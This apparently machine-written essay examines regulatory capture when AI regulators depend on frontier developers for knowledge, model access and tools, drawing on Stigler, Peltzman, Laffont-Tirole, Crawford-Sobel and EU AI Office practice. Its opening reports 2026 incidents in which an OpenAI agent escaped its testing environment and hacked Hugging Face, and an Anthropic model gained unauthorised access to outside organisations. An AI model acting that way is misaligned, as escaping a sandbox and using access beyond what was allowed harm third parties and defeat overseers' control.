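# Regulatory capture when regulators depend on AI companies for expertise and tools

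## What regulatory capture means and how it is recognised

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or their enforcement, shift towards the interests of a regulated industry and away from the public interest. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in railways, trucking, airlines and banking. It is now a worry in artificial intelligence too, because the public bodies that oversee the most capable AI models get much of what they need from the companies that train those models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are known as frontier developers.

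A 2026 case illustrates this dependence. Over the summer an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI platform. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies volunteered documents about the incidents to the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Office judged the documents insufficient and requested more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office had held enforcement powers only since August, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

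The Office was not captured in this case. It pushed back, roughly as a regulator should. But it had to ask the companies under scrutiny for much of the information it needed.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

The standard theory of capture comes from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, whose *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treated regulation as a good with a supply and a demand. Industries want to use the state's legal power to coerce, which no company has. Politicians can let them use it in exchange for votes, campaign money and party workers. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and thought the same theory could explain them.

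Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from the state. The most obvious is a cash subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments that US airlines had received by 1968, whether or not they carried mail. Control over the entry of new rivals is often worth more, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the state to suppress substitutes for its products or support complements to them. Butter producers wanted the state to suppress margarine, and airlines wanted public money for airports. The fourth favour is price fixing by the state, which an industry may want because a private cartel with more than a few members has trouble maintaining its price.

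Stigler's running example was oil import quotas, which cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. A cash grant of half that sum would apparently have served the industry just as well. Stigler argued that the industry preferred quotas because refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

A democracy can put up with this because the cost to each person is small. Spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, $5 billion is about $25 each. Hardly anyone will study petroleum policy for $25, and people can't vote on it separately, only in occasional elections that bundle it with everything else. The refiners are few and have a great deal at stake, so they study the policy and pay for campaigns. A representative who turns down ten large industries will face all ten working to elect someone else, while most of the people whom the refusal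 saved a few dollars each will never hear of it. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese explains in an account of Stigler's argument that voters with so little reason to inform themselves can neither reward the politicians who protect them nor punish the ones who do not.

According to the theory, small firms can also gain from regulation, because their political influence can exceed their share of the market. The oil quotas of 1959, for example, let the smallest refineries import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent.

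### What Stigler's tests found

Stigler tried the theory on two sets of American state laws. The first limited the weight of trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every state had a limit. Some of these laws had railway interests written all over them: Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, and 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. For the country as a whole he fitted an equation of the form

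weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of good roads).

Farmers wanted heavy trucks, while the public wanted to protect its roads. Railways feared trucks mainly on short hauls, so they should have fought hardest in states where hauls were short. All three factors were related to states' truck weight limits in the expected direction. Each extra hundred miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. The three factors together accounted for half the variation between states in the four-wheel limits, but only a quarter in the six-wheel limits, where the effect of road quality was not statistically significant.

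This is decent evidence that railways and farmers mattered, but weaker evidence that the public did not. The four-wheel figures show higher limits where the roads were better, and a legislature that cared only about its highways would have set the same pattern, because good roads can bear heavier trucks.

The second test concerned occupational licensing, under which people can be prosecuted for practising without a licence. Stigler took eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers, and tested whether states licensed them earlier where they made up more of the workforce and where more of their members lived in large cities, which makes organising easier. Nine of the twenty-two estimates were statistically significant, all in the predicted direction. Some of the other thirteen went in the opposite direction, and he called the results "not robust". He also found that members of licensed professions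 earned more than members of unlicensed ones, on average $8,741 a year against $5,768. He assumed that the gap predated the licences, though licensing could itself create such a gap by keeping out competitors.

Stigler's theory became famous much more for its logic than for its data. He himself wrote that the comparison of professions gave "a modicum" of additional support. ProMarket, a publication of the university centre named after him, is harsher, criticising the evidence for consisting of two brief case studies and the most basic regressions, with no robustness checks.

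### Why the industry seldom gets everything

If industries buy their regulation, it is puzzling that so many of them complain about it. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, supplied the missing piece in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model a politician sets the price p of the industry's product so as to maximise political support,

M(p, π),

where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as p rises, because buyers vote. It rises with π, because a profitable industry repays the favour. Profit in turn depends on price, climbing from zero at the competitive price to a peak at the monopoly price. The politician raises the price until the support that one more small rise would lose among buyers equals the support it would gain from the industry:

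−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp).

Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so dπ/dp is zero there and so is the right-hand side. The left-hand side remains nonzero because buyers still resent the price. The politician therefore sets a lower price than the industry would choose.

Suppose an industry sells 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 2 to make. The monopoly price is 6, which gives a profit of 16. Cutting the price to 5.5 saves buyers about 8 per cent on each unit and lowers the profit to 15.75, a loss of less than 2 per cent. Small cuts from the monopoly price therefore cost the industry almost nothing, so a politician has a strong reason to give the public some concession.

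A rule that reduces the industry's profits is therefore poor evidence of the regulator's independence, because the model predicts that regulators will favour the industry only partially. No agency sets the price of an AI model, but the same reasoning applies if p stands for any burden on the public that raises profit up to a point, such as exposure to an inadequately tested product.

Peltzman himself later found that the theory fits Stigler's own cases, trucking and licensing, but has difficulty explaining the health, safety and environmental regulation that was expanding just as Stigler published (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Safety rules for AI models look more like the second group.

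### Proving it

Stigler's data are dated, but his method of inference has lasted. He held that we should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects, so whoever gains from a law is whoever it was meant to benefit. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cites the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners always finds some.

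They are equally critical of the anecdotal evidence. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railways, because with age it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture the Commission, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

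For Carpenter and Moss, capture means that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore show three things:

1. a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
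3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few cases pass this test. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, since abolished, comes closest in the United States, but even there they find the third element hard to prove.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this and other work to AI, defining capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and is caused by industry influence on policymakers. The definition does not mention intent, which matters when a regulator depends on the industry. For example, an agency might test models with a developer's own test suite because it has no other, and the suite might miss a serious danger. The developer may have meant no harm, so Carpenter and Moss would probably attribute the result to a mistake or to bureaucratic drift.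 Under the looser definition, it can count as capture if the developer's influence produced the bad outcome. This definition suits dependence better, since dependence can do damage without anyone intending it. But it also makes capture easier to allege, so the other elements need more careful scrutiny.

The public-interest benchmark is the weak point in both definitions. People do not agree on what AI regulation is for (the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals), so they may disagree about whether a policy shows capture or a sensible compromise between safety and innovation. Without a stated benchmark, an accusation of capture is hard to check and easy to make, including by companies that simply want fewer rules.

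### Degrees and directions

Carpenter and Moss separate weak from strong capture by asking whether the public would be better off without the regulation. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of 100 without industry pressure. If pressure cuts that to 60, the capture is weak, because the public has lost 40 but should still want to keep the rule. If pressure turns the benefit into a net harm of 10, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to scrap the rule or to replace both it and the agency. Because the distinction depends on results, capture might still be weak even if officials served the industry wholeheartedly. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured, and that strong capture is far less common.

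The strength of capture affects the remedy. Stigler's followers tended to treat any finding of capture as a case for deregulation, but weak capture doesn't support that conclusion. It still needs a remedy, as ProMarket points out, but capture alone is rarely a good reason to dismantle a whole regulatory regime.

Deregulation can also be a sign of capture. Stigler described industries that acquire rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, where companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised. Repealing rules does not fix this kind of capture, because repeal is what the industry wanted. The usual remedy is to replace the weakened framework with a stronger one.

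Public argument about AI has mostly used "capture" in Stigler's sense, with large developers backing strict licensing to shut out small ones. Wei and colleagues also count pressure for weaker regulation, as a fair assessment of the evidence should. A developer can want both at once, such as a costly licence for newcomers and light inspection for itself.

### Influence without capture

Companies influence their regulators all the time, and the public often benefits. Companies know things about their products that officials do not, and a rule written without that knowledge may be useless or harmful. Reiss (2014) argues that the term "capture" is unhelpful for close relations between agency and industry because it condemns them in advance and hides their benefits. We can accept this point and still use the term, because under both definitions above, a policy is a result of capture only if it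 is bad and a company influenced it.

In a recent example, OpenAI had by August 2026 asked policymakers to give the US government's testing centre for AI models more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI was lobbying over the budget of a body that tests models like its own, but the request was also reasonable on most accounts of the public interest.

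### The public bodies and what they lack

That centre is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is also the title of its official NIST page. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and is "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. Its budget is $10 million a year, and as of November 2026 it had no permanent leader.

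CAISSI's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A centre is not captured merely because it helps industry on the instructions of elected leaders. To establish capture, one would have to show that industry influence led to those instructions and that the public is worse off as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government but has no power to regulate them. Its budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Only the EU AI Office can enforce a law against a developer, so "regulator" fits the other two only loosely, though their findings can still shape what governments do.

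All such bodies may need four things from the companies. The first two are technical knowledge of how the models work and fail, and staff who have that knowledge, many of whom work for developers or could. The third is access to the models, sometimes before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September 2026, after what The New Indian Express described as a negotiation between Brussels and the company (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). At least part of the delay was due to a US export order that had cut ENISA off in June (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The fourth is software for their own work, which increasingly means AI tools from the same few suppliers.

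## Relying on developers for technical knowledge

Some facts about a frontier model are known only to the company that trained it. The developer knows what went into the training data, what its staff filtered out, and which unreleased models its employees use. It also usually learns of an incident first, and may be able to decide whether anyone else finds out. This is why the EU AI Office had to work from documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the incidents of summer 2026. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, adds that intellectual property rights shield much of this material, and that companies increasingly decide in private how the technology develops.

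The law can require developers to disclose some of what they know. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But the developer writes both the summary and the report, so the regulator still needs some way to judge them.

Other knowledge is easier to get elsewhere, because academics publish a great deal about how neural networks fail and how to test them. An agency that reads this literature relies on developers mainly for facts about particular models, but its decisions often depend on those facts.

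### Paying for silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published in a journal in 1991) contains the best-known formal model of capture through information. In the model, Congress wants to regulate a firm and sets the terms, but only an agency has the time and skill to study the firm.

The firm's cost per unit is β − e. Here β depends on its technology, which is either efficient (low β) or inefficient (high β), and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. The firm knows its own β, while Congress sees only the final cost. An efficient firm can therefore pass itself off as inefficient, reach the expected cost with less effort, and keep the difference. If ψ(e) is what effort e costs the managers, and Δβ is the gap between the two technologies, the pretence is worth

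Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ),

where e is the effort that Congress asks of an inefficient firm.

The agency's job is to expose the pretence. With some probability it discovers β and can prove it, and otherwise it finds nothing. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide evidence by reporting that it found nothing. When the agency has proof that the firm is efficient, disclosure would cost the firm Φ, so the firm will pay up to Φ to keep the proof hidden. The payment is rarely cash. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, personal relationships, money for politicians with influence over the agency, and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

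Favours of this kind cost the firm 1 + λ dollars for each dollar of benefit to the agency, where λ covers the legal risk and the waste. If the agency's silence is worth Φ to the firm, Congress can therefore outbid the firm by paying the agency a bonus of Φ/(1 + λ) for hard evidence. For example, if silence is worth $10 million and each dollar of benefit costs the firm two, a bonus of $5 million is enough.

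The bonus costs public money, so Congress also tries to make silence less valuable. It asks less effort of firms that appear inefficient, which lowers Φ but leaves their costs higher than they need to be. This moves the contract closer to "cost-plus", under which the buyer covers whatever the firm spends. Nobody takes a bribe in this equilibrium, but the threat of corruption still makes the regulation worse.

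Congress also reduces the agency's discretion, which in this model means how much the final decision depends on the agency's report. If production pollutes, and Congress allows an inefficient firm less output when Congress lacks evidence about the firm's technology, environmentalists also gain when the agency withholds this evidence, and may pay it to do so. Congress responds by making output depend less on the report. Oddly, if Congress can't shut the firm down, better-organised environmentalists raise the firm's profit. Consumers want high output, which requires an informed Congress, so they gain nothing when the agency withholds evidence and have no power in this model, however well they organise.

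An AI testing body could face similar temptations. It might find that a model gives real help with building a weapon but report that its tests were inconclusive. A legislature worried about this could make less depend on the testers' findings, for example by imposing the same security requirements on every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a rule is cruder, because it also burdens harmless models, but it gives companies less to gain by influencing the testers.

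The comparison has limits. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency uses its own budget to find evidence, whereas an agency regulating AI may get much of its evidence from the firm. The firm in their model also has to give the agency something in return for influence, but a firm with better information can steer a regulator without giving it anything.

### Advice from an expert with an interest

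*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models advice from a biased expert. One case of the model shows why a regulator needs more than honesty.

Suppose a regulator must decide how lenient to make a safety rule for AI models, on a scale that starts at 0, the strictest. The best level is θ. A stricter rule loses benefits, and a more lenient one endangers the public. The regulator knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and its loss is the square of the distance between the rule and θ. The developer knows θ but would like the rule to be θ + 0.1. It can say anything without penalty, and the regulator can't check what it says.

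Without advice, the regulator's best choice is 0.5. Its expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

It would be convenient if the developer simply reported θ. But if the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each of them. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Only something vaguer is credible. The developer can truthfully say whether θ is "low" or "high", as long as the dividing line x falls where it has no reason to cheat. After "low" the regulator picks the midpoint x/2, and after "high" it picks (1 + x)/2. When θ is exactly x, the developer must be indifferent between the two rules, so its favourite level has to lie halfway between them:

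x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The regulator therefore sets the rule at 0.15 after the message "low" and at 0.65 after "high". A third message is impossible because each interval must be wider than the one before by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three intervals would need a scale at least 1.2 long.

An interval of width w adds w³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The advice has removed more than 60 per cent of the loss, even though its source is biased and nobody can check it.

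The developer sends either message only when it is true. Even so, when θ is 0.31, the developer answers "high" and the regulator adopts a rule more than twice as lenient as it should be. When θ is 1, the same answer leads to a rule that is much too strict. These errors cancel out on average, because the average rule and the average θ are both 0.5. Relying on advice therefore makes policy imprecise but doesn't bias it towards the developer.

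Suppose the regulator lets the developer decide instead of asking for advice. The developer always chooses θ + 0.1 (assuming the scale runs slightly past 1), so the loss is always 0.1², or 0.010, which is a third of the loss under advice. A regulator who cared only about the public should therefore hand over the decision, even though every rule will be too lenient.

An outsider who saw only the rules would find that they consistently favour industry, and might well call this capture. Whether that is fair depends on the benchmark. The public does worse than it would under a regulator that knew θ, but better than it would if its actual regulator had not deferred to industry. Nobody has lied or paid anyone. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent and action by the industry, and here the regulator deferred voluntarily.

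Deference also reduces the regulator's reason to learn. A regulator that found out θ for itself would have no loss. Learning θ would therefore reduce its loss by 0.031 if it would otherwise rely on advice, but by only 0.010 if it would otherwise defer. If acquiring the expertise added the equivalent of 0.02 to its loss, the regulator should do so only if it would otherwise rely on advice. A deferring regulator's ignorance would then be a rational choice, which is separate from the way an agency's knowledge can decay over time.

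### How large a bias the public can tolerate

Deference works in this example because the developer wants almost what the public wants. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) found that handing over a decision beats asking for advice as long as the expert's bias is small relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the developer's bias is b, the regulator's expected loss is b² with deference and b² + 1/48 with two-message advice, so deference is better whenever the developer can credibly send at most two messages. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly say anything, and the regulator must either defer or fall back on 0.5. Deferring is the better option until b reaches about 0.29, where b² = 1/12, and beyond that the regulator should ignore the developer.

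| Developer's bias | Credible messages | Loss with the best advice | Loss if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | none | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | none | 0.083 | 0.123 |

The regulator rarely knows the developer's bias. A developer racing to release a model before its rivals may want much more leniency than it did a year earlier. A regulator that assumes a bias of 0.1 when the truth is 0.35 will defer, and its loss will be nearly one and a half times what it would have been if it had ignored the company. It can't easily discover the mistake, because measuring the bias means comparing the developer's choices with θ, which the regulator doesn't know.

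Deference is safer if the regulator lets the developer decide only up to some limit. With a bias of 0.1, the best limit is 0.9, which reduces the loss only slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0087. With a bias of 0.35, the best limit is 0.65 and the loss falls from 0.123 to 0.065. Limited deference is then better than ignoring the developer, even though full deference would do harm. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress protects itself in a similar way, by restricting what the agency can decide.

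All of this assumes one adviser, one decision and no way to check the advice. A real regulator can sometimes demand evidence, punish a developer that misled it, or ask a rival developer. Each of these would improve on the figures above if the regulator has enough technical skill to use it.

### Complex subjects and cautious firms

Expertise is harder to acquire when the subject is complicated. McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume, starts from the argument over American banking after the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks. Their opponents wanted the government to leave the structure of finance alone and at most stop paying for failed firms. A middle group wanted to keep the industry roughly as it was and strengthen the agencies that watched it. This group appears to have won with the Dodd-Frank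 Act. Its approach requires agencies that can understand the industry they oversee. Governments that respond to frontier AI by setting up testing bodies, and otherwise let the companies build what they like, depend on much the same ability.

McCarty later modelled the problem formally in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm, and the agency can learn about the subject only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. The outcome favours the firm more as the subject becomes more complex.

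The model's second, less obvious result is that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will take over that work and use it for its own ends. For example, a developer may choose not to build a thorough test of whether its models deceive their users if it expects the regulator to turn the results into a binding limit. A tougher regulator could therefore have less information to learn from.

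That is a drawback of independence, though we can't determine from a model how large it is in AI. A legal duty to test would weaken the effect because the developer could no longer simply decline. But the developer could still test badly, and a regulator without its own expertise might not notice.

### Too much information

A developer can also overwhelm a regulator with information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in American rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, and the law requires it to consider everything it receives. Well-funded participants send letters, memoranda and formal comments, ask for meetings, petition the agency to reconsider, and go to court. Agency staff can't shut out this material to develop their own view of the problem.

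Rulemaking removes the usual reason to be brief when trying to persuade someone, which is to help them understand. Hardly anything in the law makes participants select or condense what they submit, and Wagner argues that at key points it rewards excess. She calls this "filter failure". As the record grows longer and more technical, groups with less money can no longer afford to read it and drop out. The agency then loses the people who might have told it which parts of the record didn't matter. A participant can therefore win by wearing opponents down, without persuading anyone on the merits.

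Wagner uses "information capture" to mean control gained through excessive information. Others, including von Knebel, extend the term to companies sharing only selected evidence. In Wagner's account, information capture can work even on officials who are determined to resist it, and can occur even if the dominant companies do not intend to manipulate anyone. Accidentally overloading officials with information would therefore not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent, but could under Wei and colleagues' looser one.

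Her main examples are pollution and toxics rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has a long record of binding regulation. Frontier AI has much less of one, but the conditions she names apply there too. Technical questions dominate, and public interest groups struggle to turn the details into risks that donors and journalists will notice.

Requiring developers to disclose more helps when a company withholds evidence selectively, but it worsens flooding by giving the agency more to read. Disclosure therefore does little good without people who can tell which pages matter.

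### What companies put in their comments on AI rules

If companies were flooding regulators with technical evidence, their public comments might show it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 dockets (proposed rules or requests for information) from ten US federal agencies. All 40 closely concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and discarded 10,452 as too short, most of them from individuals. Further exclusions, including duplicates from mass campaigns, left 2,664. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group.

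The researchers used a language model to extract every source that each comment cited. The model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations that people had marked by hand, and about one in five of the citations it extracted was wrong. The researchers then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for the fact that some organisations comment often.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of commenter except individuals, which does not look like flooding. At equal length, comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments did. The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited roughly eight times as many as businesses did, and civil society groups cited more than three times as many. Business comments mostly cited websites.

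Many trade associations represent these same companies. The associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, and more than twice as many government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and associations divide the work, with the companies writing informally and the associations engaging regulators in legal terms. Counting businesses alone therefore understates what industry supplies.

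Contrary to another of the researchers' expectations, businesses did not cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Just over half of the commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of the 779 produced 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5 per cent of universities'. This comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further study.

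Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This seems right about flooding regulators with citations, but it is much weaker evidence about dependence on developers. A company that has run its own tests can describe them without citing anything, while a university that wants to make the same point has to cite someone. Fewer citations could therefore mean that companies bring less knowledge, or that their knowledge isn't in the literature. The study can't distinguish between the two because it counts sources and doesn't assess what commenters say about their own systems. It also covers only public comments, and companies can tell officials things in meetings that they would never post on a government website.

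The researchers also did not measure what the comments achieved, since many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. Among the older studies they review, early ones found little evidence that business comments carried special weight, but later ones with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited the comments of well-resourced groups to reject them, probably to build a record that would stand up in court.

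### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to do the drafting, rather than leaving it to the companies. The experts wrote several drafts and took comments from nearly a thousand participants, including academics, civil society groups and companies. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected that these workshops gave the largest companies privileged access.

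The objection has some force, because the workshops let developers explain in private what they considered feasible, and few others in the process could check their claims. But having this access doesn't mean they influenced the text. To show capture, one would need to trace a weakened passage to what the developers supplied and argue that the weaker version was worse for the public, since a chair might have dropped a requirement because a developer correctly pointed out that nobody knew how to carry it out.

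Developers have a larger role in carrying out the Code than they had in writing it. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security draw up their own framework for managing severe risks, including the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. They then report to the AI Office on how they have applied it. The Office can question these documents and ask for more, but the company is the first to describe the danger and what would count as safe enough. In terms of the worked example, the Office defers to the company but has some power to object. How well this protects the public depends largely on whether the Office knows enough to use that power.

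Industry had a bigger share of the drafting when the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote its ethics guidelines, published in 2019. Von Knebel recounts that four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. The group removed proposed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and industry representatives welcomed the more positive vision that resulted. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". This looks more like capture than the Code does, though the guidelines weren't binding, and the group's membership doesn't by itself show why it changed the text.

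### Whether industry knowledge makes rules better

An obvious objection is that regulators should listen to the people who know most. This is supported by the worked example, where even biased advice cut the expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031. Practitioners seem to agree. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

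But the reply compares an advised regulator with an ignorant one. It supports consulting developers, but gives little reason to depend on them. A regulator that can check some of what developers tell it learns more from them, because developers that expect checks have less reason to be vague. The evidence on American rulemaking doesn't settle the matter, since it concerns whether comments change rules rather than whether the rules improve.

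Asking several companies helps regulators when the companies' interests differ, which is why Wagner recommends setting dominant participants against each other. For example, companies that sell access to their models and companies that give their models away will probably challenge each other's claims about licensing. They have less reason to challenge each other about how much testing the law should require before release, because most of them would save money if it required less. Agreement among five developers on that question is therefore little better evidence than one developer's opinion.

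A more radical answer is to write fewer rules that need this knowledge. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather enough information to regulate fast-moving technology well, and that trying to do so invites the largest companies to shape the result. He would rely mostly on existing general law, such as liability for harm, fraud and breach of contract. Regulators would then not need developers' help to define in advance what is safe. American courts can also compel a company to hand over internal documents, which an agency with only voluntary agreements cannot do.

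Still, a court usually acts after someone has been hurt, and judges need experts to explain the documents. Waiting may be acceptable for ordinary harms, such as defamation by a chatbot, but for the severe dangers that frontier testing is meant to catch, it would mean learning θ from an accident.

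## Adopting the industry's outlook: cognitive and cultural capture

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the regulator knows that the developer wants a more lenient rule than the public does, so it discounts the developer's advice. A regulator that has come to want the same thing as the developer loses this protection, because the biased advice now seems reasonable to it. Scholars call it cognitive or cultural capture when officials come to see problems as the industry does without being bribed or threatened. Most research on it concerns banking and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

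### The charge against the Federal Reserve

In a paper for the August 2008 Jackson Hole conference, an annual meeting of central bankers, the economist Willem Buiter accused the US Federal Reserve of "cognitive regulatory capture" by Wall Street. He argued that during the first year of the financial crisis the Fed had repeatedly given financial firms more than the economy needed, although better options were available.

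The Fed had cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points since August 2007. It made 0.75 points of that cut at an unscheduled meeting in January 2008, when, according to Buiter, the only news was a fall in share prices and fear of further falls. It also lent to investment firms against securities that had no reliable market price, and let a bank acting as the borrower's agent value them, although that bank had an obvious reason to value them generously.

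Buiter thought Fed officials had absorbed the financial sector's aims and fears "as if by osmosis", a phrase that Kwak (2014) quotes in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. He did not claim that anyone had bought the Fed. In his view, the Fed believed what Wall Street told it about the sector's pain and what this meant for everyone else. The European Central Bank, which did not supervise banks at the time, seemed to him much less moved by such pleading.

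Buiter's evidence was mainly the decisions themselves, which makes the charge hard to prove. A central bank can have good reasons to cut rates when share prices fall, since the fall reduces spending and may signal a coming recession. He accepted this, so he had to argue that the cuts were larger than those reasons could justify. The Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008) recounts that Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, defended the Fed in the same session.

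About three weeks later the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the panic that followed helped push the United States into its deepest slump since the 1930s. Buiter had thought Wall Street exaggerated how much its troubles could hurt the wider economy. On that point the Fed's supposedly captured view now looks closer to the truth than his. His objection to how the Fed valued securities doesn't depend on that forecast and has held up better.

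### From a shared outlook to a decision

James Kwak, a law professor, describes three routes by which an industry can shape what regulators believe: identity, status and relationships.

People trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. Regulators' decisions also depend on how they see their job. In the 1990s a US banking agency had to decide whether late fees on credit cards counted as "interest", which would free national banks from many states' limits on those fees. An official who saw her job as keeping the market efficient would have been receptive to the argument that uniform rules make credit cheaper, while one who saw it as protecting borrowers would have looked harder for a flaw in that argument. Both could have been honest. But until 2010 no federal agency had protecting financial consumers as its main task, so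 the first kind of official was more common. Kwak tells of a bank examiner who said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the examiner for one of the people setting up the new consumer agency.

Status works differently. People defer to those they look up to, even on matters where that standing is irrelevant. In one experiment, players received better offers in a bargaining game if the organisers had named them "stars" after a trivia quiz. In banking, the effect probably mattered most where the mathematics was hard. Banks proposed statistical models for calculating how much capital they should hold against losses. Regulators who couldn't follow the models had to choose between an old rule that everybody knew was crude and a new method that famous economists endorsed. Siding with the economists was a reasonable guess, and it also associated the regulators with people of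 high status.

Relationships also matter, because officials find it harder to act against people they meet regularly. An official may soften or delay a finding to avoid an unpleasant conversation. Consumer groups could build the same ties, but few can afford to visit an agency month after month. In early 2011 the chair of the US derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of its 475 meetings over the previous five months.

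All three routes matter more when the subject is complex and the agency has little capacity of its own, because an official who can't judge an argument tends to judge the person making it. The results also last, because an official who has adopted the industry's beliefs won't switch sides for a better offer, as a bribed official would, and may not know where those beliefs came from.

The experiments that Kwak cites involve students, soldiers and supermarket cashiers rather than regulators. He claims only that cultural capture contributed to financial deregulation, alongside academic economics and presidents who appointed people who already favoured it. Two years later, Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that the effect is hard to show in practice, because any regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes.

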